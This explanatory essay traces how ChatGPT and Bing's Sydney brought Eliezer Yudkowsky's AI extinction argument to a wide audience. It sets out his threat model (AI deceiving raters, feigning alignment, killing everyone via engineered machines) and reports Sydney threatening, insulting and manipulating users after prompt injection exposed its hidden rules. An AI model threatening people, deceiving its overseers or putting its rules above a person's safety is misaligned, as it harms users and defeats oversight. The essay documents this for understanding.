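# How ChatGPT, Bing's Sydney and GPT-4 brought Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism to a mass audience, 2022–2023

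## What Yudkowsky argued before ChatGPT, and who was listening

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has warned for more than two decades that artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than people could kill everyone. By 2022 he thought it very probably would. He argued this mainly on LessWrong, an online forum he founded, and mainly to people who already worried about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that users came to know as Sydney in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. By April 2023 Yudkowsky had made his case on widely shared podcasts and in TIME magazine, and a reporter had asked the White House press secretary about it. To judge how much of that change is due to the chatbots, readers need to know what he had argued before their release, and to whom.

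Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem. This problem, now usually called alignment, is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In a profile, TIME (2023) called him one of the founders of the alignment field.

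From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI worked mainly on building a community of people who cared about threats to humanity's survival and about reasoning well. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as that community's blog, and he has written hundreds of articles there on the dangers of AI. In 2013, MIRI shifted its main focus to theoretical alignment research.

### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky published his fullest statement of the case before ChatGPT, *AGI Ruin* (2022), on LessWrong on 5 June 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. The post is a list of 43 points, which he himself called poorly organized. Its main line runs as follows:

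1. AI capability can rise far above the human level.
2. A highly capable system can have almost any goal.
3. Nobody knows how to give such a system a goal of their choosing.
4. The first serious failure kills everyone, so nobody gets to correct it.

Conclusion (the doom argument): AI far smarter than humans, built with present methods, would very probably kill everyone.

Yudkowsky's example of how far AI capability can go is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. He sees no reason for general ability to stop at the human level either. The extreme case is superintelligence, an AI that outperforms all of humanity at every cognitive task. To show how intelligence could become physical power, he describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, has proteins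 shipped back, and bribes or persuades someone to mix them into a first microscopic factory. The factory builds machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everybody at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what such a system could do. It is also the least tested part of his argument, since nobody has built such machines. A reader who doubts them has to decide whether an AI could achieve the same result another way.

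Philosophers call the claim about goals the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky takes it for granted in *AGI Ruin* and sends readers who don't accept it to some other introduction, but he does explain why training leaves goals so free. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing similar corrects a bad goal as long as the system behaves well on the cases its trainers test. The danger comes from combining this thesis with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals are served by the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". People can switch machines off and they occupy resources, so a powerful system that is merely indifferent to them would still have reason to remove them.

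Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can instil a chosen goal in an AI is about present methods. Developers train modern AI, including large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT (programs trained to predict text, which can then converse, write and code), by gradient descent. They repeatedly score the system's outputs and adjust its internal numbers to improve the score. This shapes the system's behaviour, but Yudkowsky argues that it gives developers no general way to put a particular goal inside the system or to check which goal is there, since a well-meaning system and one waiting for a chance to pursue other goals could produce the same answers in training. He thinks that asking people to rate the answers doesn't solve this problem, because raters make predictable mistakes and a system can also earn high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters.

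His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors strictly for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky expects the objection that gradient descent differs from natural selection, and he answers that evolution is the only observed case of a selection process producing a general intelligence. That may be so, but one case is weak support for near-certainty about how a different process will turn out.

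He thinks most of the lethality comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". Researchers can experiment safely on weak systems, but he expects some of the worst problems, such as a system deliberately looking more aligned than it is, to appear only once systems are strong enough to gain from them. By then, a mistake is fatal. He does not call alignment impossible, and thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries people would work out which ideas were sound. He would even accept an AGI that did some world-changing task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

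Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, disputed this step in a LessWrong post two weeks later. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn little about it from experiments and failures beforehand. If weaker systems show the important failures early, the fourth step is much less convincing, and the first three describe a hard engineering problem that people have time to work on.

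Yudkowsky also argued that AI companies could not prevent disaster by holding back, because two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. Holding back would only delay the disaster, he wrote, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. In June 2022 he mentioned such a halt in passing and did not propose it.

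### A failed research programme and a grim winter

By then Yudkowsky had also given up on his institute's main project. In 2017 MIRI had begun looking for new foundations for AI that would make a system alignable from the start without relying on gradient descent. It kept most of the work unpublished. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published in December 2020, executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Part of the reason was slow progress, since he thought the whole field faced a deadline, the arrival of AGI. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

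MIRI's problems were not financial. The foundation Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million that year, and it spent a little over $7.4 million. MIRI decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors. Some of the staff left. The leadership also remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from other people.

Over the next year Yudkowsky debated the matter with other researchers in online chats. On 11 November 2021 MIRI (2021) published the first transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from a chat held in early September in which the other participants are anonymous by default. Asked how he would direct the field's researchers, Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know, that the position looked "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a miracle, meaning some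 error in his picture of the world that happened to make things easier, and could prepare to use it. He described this preparation as trying to die with more dignity, almost five months before the post that made the phrase notorious. He also said that almost everybody in alignment research was avoiding the hard central problems, because researchers like projects that they know will succeed and yield a paper.

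More logs followed under the name *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. In them, Yudkowsky talked with people including Christiano, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Richard Ngo (who moved to OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the argument was about how fast AI would advance. Yudkowsky defended what MIRI's index of the series calls a "hard takeoff". On this view, nobody knows how to build AGI or how far off it is, and when someone finds out how, the discovery will probably be a surprise and lead very quickly to systems that can save or destroy the world. Christiano expected more gradual progress. Yudkowsky's view seems to imply that ordinary people would see little sign of the danger until very late, so he had less reason than Christiano to count on the public noticing it in time.

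The series ended in March 2022 with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), and MIRI then invited readers to ask the participants questions.

### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that it was obvious by now that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

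He gave dignity a unit of measurement, humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log odds = log₂ (p / (1 − p))

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds. If humanity has a 1% chance of survival, the odds are 1 to 99 and the log odds are about −6.63. A project that raises the chance to 2% changes the odds to 2 to 98 and the log odds to about −5.61, which adds about 1.01 bits of dignity. Moving from 50% to 51% is also a gain of one percentage point, but it adds only about 0.06 bits.

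The measure suits someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless. Yudkowsky pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at the bottom, where even excellent work hardly moves the percentage. On the log-odds scale that curve is a straight line, so work at the bottom counts as much as work in the middle. Bits also add up to a real chance of success, since about 6.6 of them raise the odds from 1% to 50%, and Yudkowsky granted that enough dignity would amount to survival. He advised readers not to get their hopes up, because he expected further bad news to cancel out their gains.

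Most of the post is advice, in questions and answers, on how to behave if one believes all this. He warned against adopting a hopeful assumption just because everyone is dead anyway if it's false. People who do this once do it again, he argued, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't theirs. He told readers not to run wailing through the streets, lie to keep others calm, or abandon their ethics for schemes that would fail regardless.

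Asked whether it was wise to speak so plainly when some listeners might panic, Yudkowsky replied that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, that this "hasn't particularly worked", and that no plans were left for a panic to disrupt. This removed one reason for discretion ten months before the first of his big podcast interviews in 2023. Yet he wrote in the same post that getting people to listen was not the main problem. If DeepMind and the AI company Anthropic both heeded the warning and held back, he argued, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

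The post was only partly an April Fool's joke. Its last question is whether all of it is one, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" before telling the reader to choose between the two possibilities by working out what is true. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, a colleague at MIRI explained that the title was a joke, because thinking that doom is likely is not a strategy, and so was that last answer, but the rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's views. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share his outlook. The colleague had surveyed them a year earlier, and the five who replied had put the chance of AI ruining the future at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five people are too few to represent the institute, but the spread suggests that its researchers did not all share Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

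This distinction was lost when TIME reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky had announced a change in MIRI's mission, with humanity's chance of survival at 0%, and added that this was no April Fools' joke. As support, TIME cited MIRI's policy of not matching employees' retirement savings. A spokesperson explained that AI would disrupt the future too much, for worse or for better, for ordinary retirement planning to make sense. TIME was right that the pessimism was serious, but wrong about the change of mission. The 0% must also have been rounded, because Yudkowsky wrote that a project that doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" adds one bit, measured in log odds. Doubling a true zero would add nothing, since it would still be zero, with log odds of minus infinity. The TIME profile itself gives his 2023 estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity as 99%, not 100%.

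Some readers accepted Yudkowsky's reasoning about the odds but disliked the phrase "dying with dignity". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish was willing to suppose that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximize its log odds of survival. But he found the framing demotivating and depressing, since the phrase normally brings to mind a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He proposed "playing to your outs" instead, an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind looks for her "outs", the unlikely draws that could still win the game, and plays so as to be ready for one of them. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a healthier mindset, though he was confident only that it worked better for himself and people like him. He added that a leading alignment researcher had just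 told him about losing motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail.

Several commenters answered that people working on AI do not know their outs, unlike a card player, who knows what is in the deck. Someone who believes he has found the only out may do something reckless to reach it. Doing enormous damage is easier than solving alignment, so a few such people could outweigh the many whom the slogan had cheered up, whereas "dignity" at least suggests caution. Ladish called the worry legitimate but replied that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. The evidence on whether Yudkowsky's phrase demotivated people is anecdotal and mixed. One LessWrong reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears, and another that it had finally convinced them to work on alignment.

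### The readers and everyone else

These exchanges took place among people who already knew the vocabulary. *AGI Ruin* seems written for them rather than to persuade the public. It starts by assuming that readers understand orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and its closing points are about recruitment. Yudkowsky complains that the field of AI safety is making no real progress, that no organization has a plan worth the name, and that after twenty-one years he is still the only person able to write such a list. He warns that reading it will not make anyone a core alignment researcher, because the skill that counts is being able to write it unprompted.

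The best-known replies came from the same circle. Christiano's scored 889 points on LessWrong, and a post in August 2022 giving the opinions of DeepMind's alignment team on the arguments scored 395. These are high scores for the forum, and the DeepMind post shows that researchers at a leading AI company took Yudkowsky seriously enough to answer him in detail, but the replies and their scores are little evidence of interest outside that circle.

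MIRI, too, had aimed its outreach mostly at people who might do technical work on alignment, and it put policymakers and the public ahead of research only in 2023. Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that he could win over a wider audience. In the comments on "Death With Dignity", one said that it took about a year to convince even a clever acquaintance that AI might be dangerous, and that ordinary people weren't worth the attempt. Another had a brother who refused to look into the subject because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with something of a cult around him. Others pointed out that far fewer people would have heard of the problem without Yudkowsky. The commenters were guessing, since nobody had yet tried the argument on a large general audience that had seen a capable AI.

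Warnings about AI had occasionally reached a general audience before ChatGPT. The Financial Times reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, and in the same year the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. In 2018 the author Sam Harris interviewed Yudkowsky at length on his podcast, which gave Yudkowsky a good chance to make his argument to a large audience with no particular tie to LessWrong. He did not receive a run of invitations afterward like the one that came after ChatGPT.

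The general press only occasionally mentioned extinction by AI in 2022. The philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which treats an AI takeover as one of several threats to humanity's long-term prospects, got wide coverage that August, but most of it was about effective altruism, the movement MacAskill helped to found. In late November Vox, which had a section devoted to that movement's concerns, ran an article by Kelsey Piper on AI researchers' growing fear of their own work. The year's most prominent story about a chatbot began in June, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told the Washington Post that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google denied it, and readers could not judge for themselves because Google had not released LaMDA.

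## ChatGPT: millions of people try a capable AI for themselves

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, opened a chatbot called ChatGPT to the public. Anyone who signed up could type a question or request and get a fluent answer within seconds, for free. People who read about LaMDA that summer had not been able to try it and judge for themselves. OpenAI (2022) called the release a research preview and wanted users' feedback on ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses.

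### How OpenAI turned a text predictor into a chatbot

ChatGPT began as a large language model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had finished training in early 2022. Such a model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. OpenAI therefore tuned it in three steps:

1. Human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI combined these with examples it had used for InstructGPT, an earlier model tuned to follow instructions, and trained the model to imitate the assistant's replies.
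2. OpenAI took conversations between the trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and had the model write several alternatives. Trainers ranked them. From the rankings OpenAI built a second program, the reward model, which predicts how well people would like a reply.
3. The chatbot wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot's internal numbers to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

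OpenAI calls the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. It relies on people rating answers, which Yudkowsky had criticized in *AGI Ruin* because raters make predictable mistakes. In a harmless example that OpenAI reported at the launch, ChatGPT was often long-winded, partly because the trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

ChatGPT also sometimes gave plausible answers that were wrong. OpenAI expected this to be hard to fix, because the reinforcement stage had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. These faults illustrate the gap between the behaviour a developer rewards and the behaviour it wants, though faults in a weak system don't show whether a strong one would be dangerous.

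### Where the user numbers come from

ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days of its release, according to OpenAI. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, a feature for Fortune magazine, gives this figure without a source, but Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, traces it to a tweet by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

The more famous figure, 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, was an estimate by analysts at the investment bank UBS, which Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. The analysts used data from Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, which put the average at about 13 million unique visitors a day that month, more than double the December level. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years.

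UBS also estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), from the technology policy think tank ITIF. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) reports a UBS estimate of 123 million a month, described as unique visitors in one place and active users in another. The two measures differ slightly, since someone who uses both a phone and a laptop may count as two visitors. In February, a podcast host told Yudkowsky that apparently more than 100 million people had logged on.

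Even if UBS's estimate was double the true number of users, ChatGPT had reached tens of millions of people in two months, far more than had ever followed the argument about AI on LessWrong.

### A small change in capability and a large one in exposure

The technology had changed much less than the number of people using it. OpenAI had released GPT-3, the predecessor of the GPT-3.5 series, in May 2020. GPT-3 got plenty of press coverage but, according to Thompson, took about two years to gain a million subscribed users.

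Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2023 that the model for ChatGPT had been available through the company's API, which lets programmers build on its models, for about ten months before the chatbot came out. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he had expected somebody else to build a chatbot with it. He believed people wanted to use these models through dialogue, and OpenAI had kept urging developers to offer that.

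Before its release, OpenAI did not see ChatGPT as a breakthrough. Kahn reports that the first testers didn't know what to talk to it about. The company then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, ran into problems including a lack of suitable data, and released the general chatbot almost as a last resort. Brockman admitted that he had doubted it would work. Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the hype. On launch day, VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* described ChatGPT as an early demo. It also covered davinci-003, a new model in the same series that remained little known outside the industry.

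The tuning did add some capability by making the model more useful. But people who had used OpenAI's models through the API in the autumn of 2022 would have learned fairly little from ChatGPT about what AI could do, while those who had never used a language model would have learned a great deal.

Yudkowsky took much the same view in his February 2023 interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. In the *Full Transcript*, he says that GPT-3 was the big leap and that ChatGPT was a "commercialization" of it. He grants that the whole thing would look like one giant leap to people who had never heard of the earlier models.

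When a host asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT itself, Yudkowsky answered "Zero", because it was not smart enough to do anything really wrong, or really right. Users kept finding prompts that brought out hidden abilities, but he argued that each discovery was a small step and that taking over the world would need a very large one. ChatGPT also sometimes failed to predict what a human would write next, the task its developers had trained it on most heavily. He reasoned that if it had the abilities it seemed to lack, it would probably be using them there.

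He added that ChatGPT does not get smarter with use, so people could run it any number of times without destroying the world. He worried about the next systems and the money that ChatGPT was attracting to them. He thought most of the money would be wasted, but that even 1% of $10 billion could achieve something. He hoped, but did not predict, that the technology would stall because it was too unreliable for jobs that need to go right 99.999% of the time, and that a ten-year slump in AI would follow.

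Yet he also said "I did not see ChatGPT coming". He had not foreseen Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text descriptions, or AI systems that could beat people in rap battles while still being clearly much dumber than them. He was listing strange things that might happen before the end, so he seems to have meant that he didn't foresee what weak AI could do, rather than how popular a chatbot would be.

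The admission doesn't refute the doom argument, which isn't about what systems far below human level can do. But AI progress has surprised him more than once, which is some reason to discount his confidence about how it ends. ChatGPT did not make him more worried in general. He said that alarm bells had gone off for him in 2015 and that he was now watching what he had feared come true. His argument in early 2023 was largely the one he had made the previous June, so new reasoning doesn't explain why it reached a wider audience.

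### How exposure could widen the audience

Before ChatGPT, anyone warning that AI might become dangerous first had to persuade people that it might become capable. ChatGPT let people check this for themselves. In its first 24 hours, according to Kahn, a software executive had it debug his code, a food blogger got a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, an engineer asked for a *Seinfeld* script, a dermatologist asked it medical questions and many students had it do their homework. Seeing one program do all of this made it easier to believe that a machine could have general ability.

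Using ChatGPT makes the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, that AI capability can rise far above the human level, easier to believe, but only by making a high level seem less remote. A conversation with ChatGPT can't test the other three steps, which concern whether a powerful system would have bad goals, whether developers could choose those goals, and whether people would survive a first failure.

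The Bankless interview is the clearest sign that ChatGPT brought Yudkowsky listeners. The hosts had wanted to do an episode on AI, and Ryan Sean Adams opened by bringing up ChatGPT because it had just "jumped onto the scene" for mainstream people. His co-host, David Hoffman, said everyone was wondering whether this was the moment when AI started to become part of their world. Both men work in the technology business and were already interested in the future, so they are weak evidence about the general public. ChatGPT also explains why they invited Yudkowsky better than why he accepted, since he said he had time for podcasts because he was on something of a sabbatical.

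News organizations reacted more slowly than users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT sparks media frenzy similar to Bitcoin in 2021* summarizes a study of American news coverage published by the Columbia Journalism Review. The study found that the mainstream media took about eight weeks to cover the story heavily, and that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI contributed to the increase. The number of articles peaked on 7 and 8 February, around the time Microsoft announced its new Bing and shortly after Google unveiled its own chatbot, Bard. The study also found that television stations began running stories on chatbots nearly every day in early 2023, and that business channels covered ChatGPT more than cable news did.

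This timing suggests that corporate announcements did at least as much as the release to put AI at the top of the news, but ChatGPT had prompted many of those announcements. According to reports that Kahn cites, Google declared an internal "code red" in response to ChatGPT and planned to demonstrate a search engine with a chat interface within the year and to release 20 new AI products. Google had been reluctant to release LaMDA for fear of damaging its reputation, but according to the New York Times, it now planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

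This news showed Google, a leading developer, abandoning some of its caution because a rival had moved first, which made it easier to believe Yudkowsky's claim that restraint by one company would not save anyone. However, the risk Google was reconsidering was mainly embarrassment, and a company might respond quite differently to a danger to everybody's lives, including its own employees'.

OpenAI had argued that exposure to its technology would educate people. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, told Fortune that the company wanted to release its technology to "minimize the shock impact on society" of really powerful systems, and that disruption would be worse if people had no experience of what was coming. Some of OpenAI's critics thought that releasing ChatGPT was itself dangerous, but Murati was probably right that a release would get people thinking about more powerful AI.

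### What the news coverage was about

Most coverage in the first two months dealt with ChatGPT's uses and the everyday problems it might cause. On 6 December the trade publication AIwire (2022) listed writing content, debugging code and answering customers' queries among the uses.

Kahn's feature of 25 January lists many problems with ChatGPT. School districts in New York City, Baltimore and Los Angeles had blocked it on their networks to prevent cheating. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many were plausible but wrong. The security company Check Point had got it to write every phase of a cyberattack. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, warned of a flood of misinformation. The Columbia Journalism Review reported the same worry from Joan Donovan, a disinformation researcher at Harvard, who pointed out that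 chatbots can't tell true information from false.

Kahn's feature also mentioned extinction, but it was Altman who raised it. At an event for investors on 12 January, he said that the good case for AI was so good that describing it made you sound crazy, and that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". Kahn ended the main text of the feature with this remark. The next day Fortune put it in the headline of a separate report on the comments, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT ...* (Bove, 2023). Yudkowsky does not appear in Kahn's feature, which also quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht calling the idea of AGI "just silly".

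Altman's prominence fits an older pattern of AI reporting that follows companies. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, describes research on British coverage from 2018 in which nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry. Such coverage is usually favourable to AI, but reporters who follow companies will also report it if the head of the most talked-about one says that everyone might die.

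*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) provides the best measurement of how the coverage changed. The researchers collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Times of India. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842. The researchers call this a tenfold increase in their abstract, but the counts show a little more than a sixfold increase. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles appeared before the release.

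Ryazanov and colleagues then used a program to label each sentence about AI by the type of situation it describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other labels. Two of the researchers also sorted 200 danger-related sentences from each period by hand. Each range below gives their two counts.

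| What the sentence presents as the danger | Before (of 200) | After (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or danger to humanity | 21–23 | 33–35 |
| Broad or unspecified dangers of AI | 26–32 | 56–61 |
| Crime and cheating | 4–9 | 16–17 |
| Loss of jobs | 5–6 | 11–16 |
| Specific reported cases | 0–6 | 7–11 |
| All sentences with AI as the source of danger | 62–70 | 128–135 |

Extinction was a familiar theme before ChatGPT's release and grew more slowly than most other themes. Its share of the sentences that present AI as a source of danger fell from about a third to about a quarter. The proportion of articles that mention AGI stayed at about 1.9%.

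In absolute terms, though, there were so many more articles about AI that the number mentioning AGI rose from 15 to 100, and the number of danger-related labels rose from about 860 to about 8,100. Someone reading the news at random was therefore much more likely to come across the idea that AI might kill everyone, although a person who read only articles about AI would have noticed a smaller change.

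The study can't show how much of this was due to ChatGPT, because its second period runs to 31 May 2023 and includes Sydney, GPT-4 and Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Ryazanov and colleagues make no formal claim about causes. They also note signs that Google, which they used to find the articles, favours recent results, and this could exaggerate the growth. The length of the second period may also explain why extinction ranks above both cheating and job losses in the table, although the stories from December and January suggest the opposite order.

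None of this shows whether using ChatGPT made people more receptive to the doom argument, and using it could easily have had the opposite effect. Adams told Yudkowsky that he had found ChatGPT very friendly and very useful, and that it had written him a heartfelt poem. OpenAI had trained it to refuse inappropriate requests, and it mostly did. An ordinary user would see this as modest evidence that developers can make an AI behave. Yudkowsky's reply is that good behaviour from a weak system reveals little about the goals of a strong one, but this depends on arguments that such a user had not yet heard.

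## Bing's Sydney: a chatbot that threatened its users

On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot that could search the web and summarize what it found. Microsoft was by then a major investor in OpenAI. People joined a waiting list to use the chatbot, and within about a week some of those admitted were publishing conversations in which it insulted, accused or threatened them. ChatGPT had given its users little reason to expect such behavior from a chatbot.

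### From the launch to the limits

Before each conversation, Microsoft's chatbot received a page of written instructions that users could not see. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, soon got the chatbot to print them by using prompt injection, which means typing text that the model obeys in place of its operator's instructions. On 9 February Simon Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, posted extracts. The instructions included the chatbot's code name, Sydney, which it was forbidden to disclose, and required it to refuse if a user asked for its rules.

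Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got essentially the same text by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI, which suggested that the chatbot had not simply made the document up. He posted the text on Twitter. According to the Wikipedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*, Microsoft told journalists that Sydney was an internal code name for an earlier version of the chat feature, which it was phasing out.

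On 12 February a Reddit user asked the chatbot where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. It answered that the film would not come out until December 2022. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the rest of the exchange. The chatbot first gave the date correctly as 12 February 2023, but when the user pointed out that 2022 was over, it changed the date to 12 February 2022 and stuck to that. It suggested that the user's phone had a virus, called the user rude, and declared "I have been a good Bing". It ended by demanding that the user apologise or change the subject, and offered a button for each.

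Two days later von Hagen published a more sinister reply. He had told the chatbot his name and asked what it knew about him, what its honest opinion of him was, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. It ran a web search, found his tweet about its instructions and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety". It wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him, but added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". It also threatened to report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. The choice between its rules and his safety had come from von Hagen's question.

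Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, then asked the chatbot about von Hagen. This time it called von Hagen friendly and intelligent and said he showed no sign of malice. Over about two hours, Thompson got it to play other characters, including "Venom", which it made up after he asked it to imagine an AI that was its opposite. Some of its answers disappeared from the screen soon after appearing. When he called the chatbot a girl and refused to apologize, it told him that he was not a good person and that it would block him.

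The best-known conversation appeared in the New York Times on 16 February, when the technology columnist Kevin Roose published his whole transcript. Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. Michael Dorf's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal* quotes its list of acts that might "hypothetically" satisfy such a self, including hacking into websites and manipulating users into doing dangerous things. When Roose pushed further, the chatbot wrote about making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, and then a safety filter replaced the message with a bland refusal. Later the chatbot told Roose that it loved him and kept insisting that he was unhappy in his marriage.

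Some readers thought this came out of nowhere, which was partly true. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the transcript in his roundup *AI #1* and showed how Roose had led up to it. Roose had regained the model's cooperation with easy questions, assured it that he was its friend and asked it for a secret it had never told anyone. A confession of love is a likely way to continue such a scene. But Roose did nothing to encourage the attack on his marriage, which went on long after he had said he was married.

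In another long conversation, the chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

Around 17 February Microsoft limited users to five messages per conversation and 50 a day, and added filters that cut the chatbot off when users got it talking about its opinions or feelings. Microsoft soon began to relax these limits. By 24 February users could send 100 messages a day, according to Willison (2023), *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*.

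### Why it behaved that way

Microsoft gave only partial explanations, and many outsiders who tried to work out the rest suspected the model's tuning. On 15 February Willison pointed out that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, had been public since November without producing anything like this range of strange conversations. The leaked instructions made him wonder whether Microsoft had skipped that stage and relied on telling a newer OpenAI model how to behave. One instruction was to give replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", which he thought might explain much of the behaviour.

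Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made a more detailed guess in a comment on the LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He proposed that Sydney was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned it on sample dialogues without human feedback. Microsoft had said that the model was more powerful than ChatGPT but would not identify it. The chatbot repeated itself in the way untuned models do. Less than two and a half months had passed since ChatGPT's release, which Gwern thought was far too little time for Microsoft to rebuild OpenAI's feedback process and fit the result into a search engine.

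He was right about the model. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing ran on it. Gwern later added a note saying that the absence of human feedback had been confirmed too, but Microsoft's announcement didn't confirm this, so it is likely rather than established. In the Bloomberg column *Worse than wrong, Microsoft's 'Sydney' is too convincing*, Parmy Olson considered another possibility, that Microsoft had made its chatbot more erratic by deliberately making it friendlier than ChatGPT and giving it more personality.

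The rush to compete with ChatGPT may explain why Microsoft launched Sydney with its faults, but it did not cause them, because the behaviour is older than ChatGPT. On 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about rude replies from a new Bing chat mode, which the company was quietly testing. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found the same arguing there, along with an obsession with a battle between the chatbot's creator and someone called Sophia. The thread also weakens a defence by Microsoft's chief technology officer, who told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", since Microsoft could have discovered the behaviour from the complaint. Willison guessed that the complaint was so incomprehensible that nobody passed it on to the right people.

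The most direct explanation from inside the company came from Mikhail Parakhin, the executive who appears to have been in charge of Bing. He told Willison that his team had missed a kind of attack. If a user kept writing rude or strange things for several turns, the model lost track of who had said what and began to predict the user's next message instead of answering it. A hostile user would then get hostility back. This explanation fits the limit of five messages and probably covers many of the cases, but not von Hagen's. The threat to him seems to have been the chatbot's very first reply, because it begins with a version of "This is Bing", an introduction that the leaked rules allowed only at the start of a conversation.

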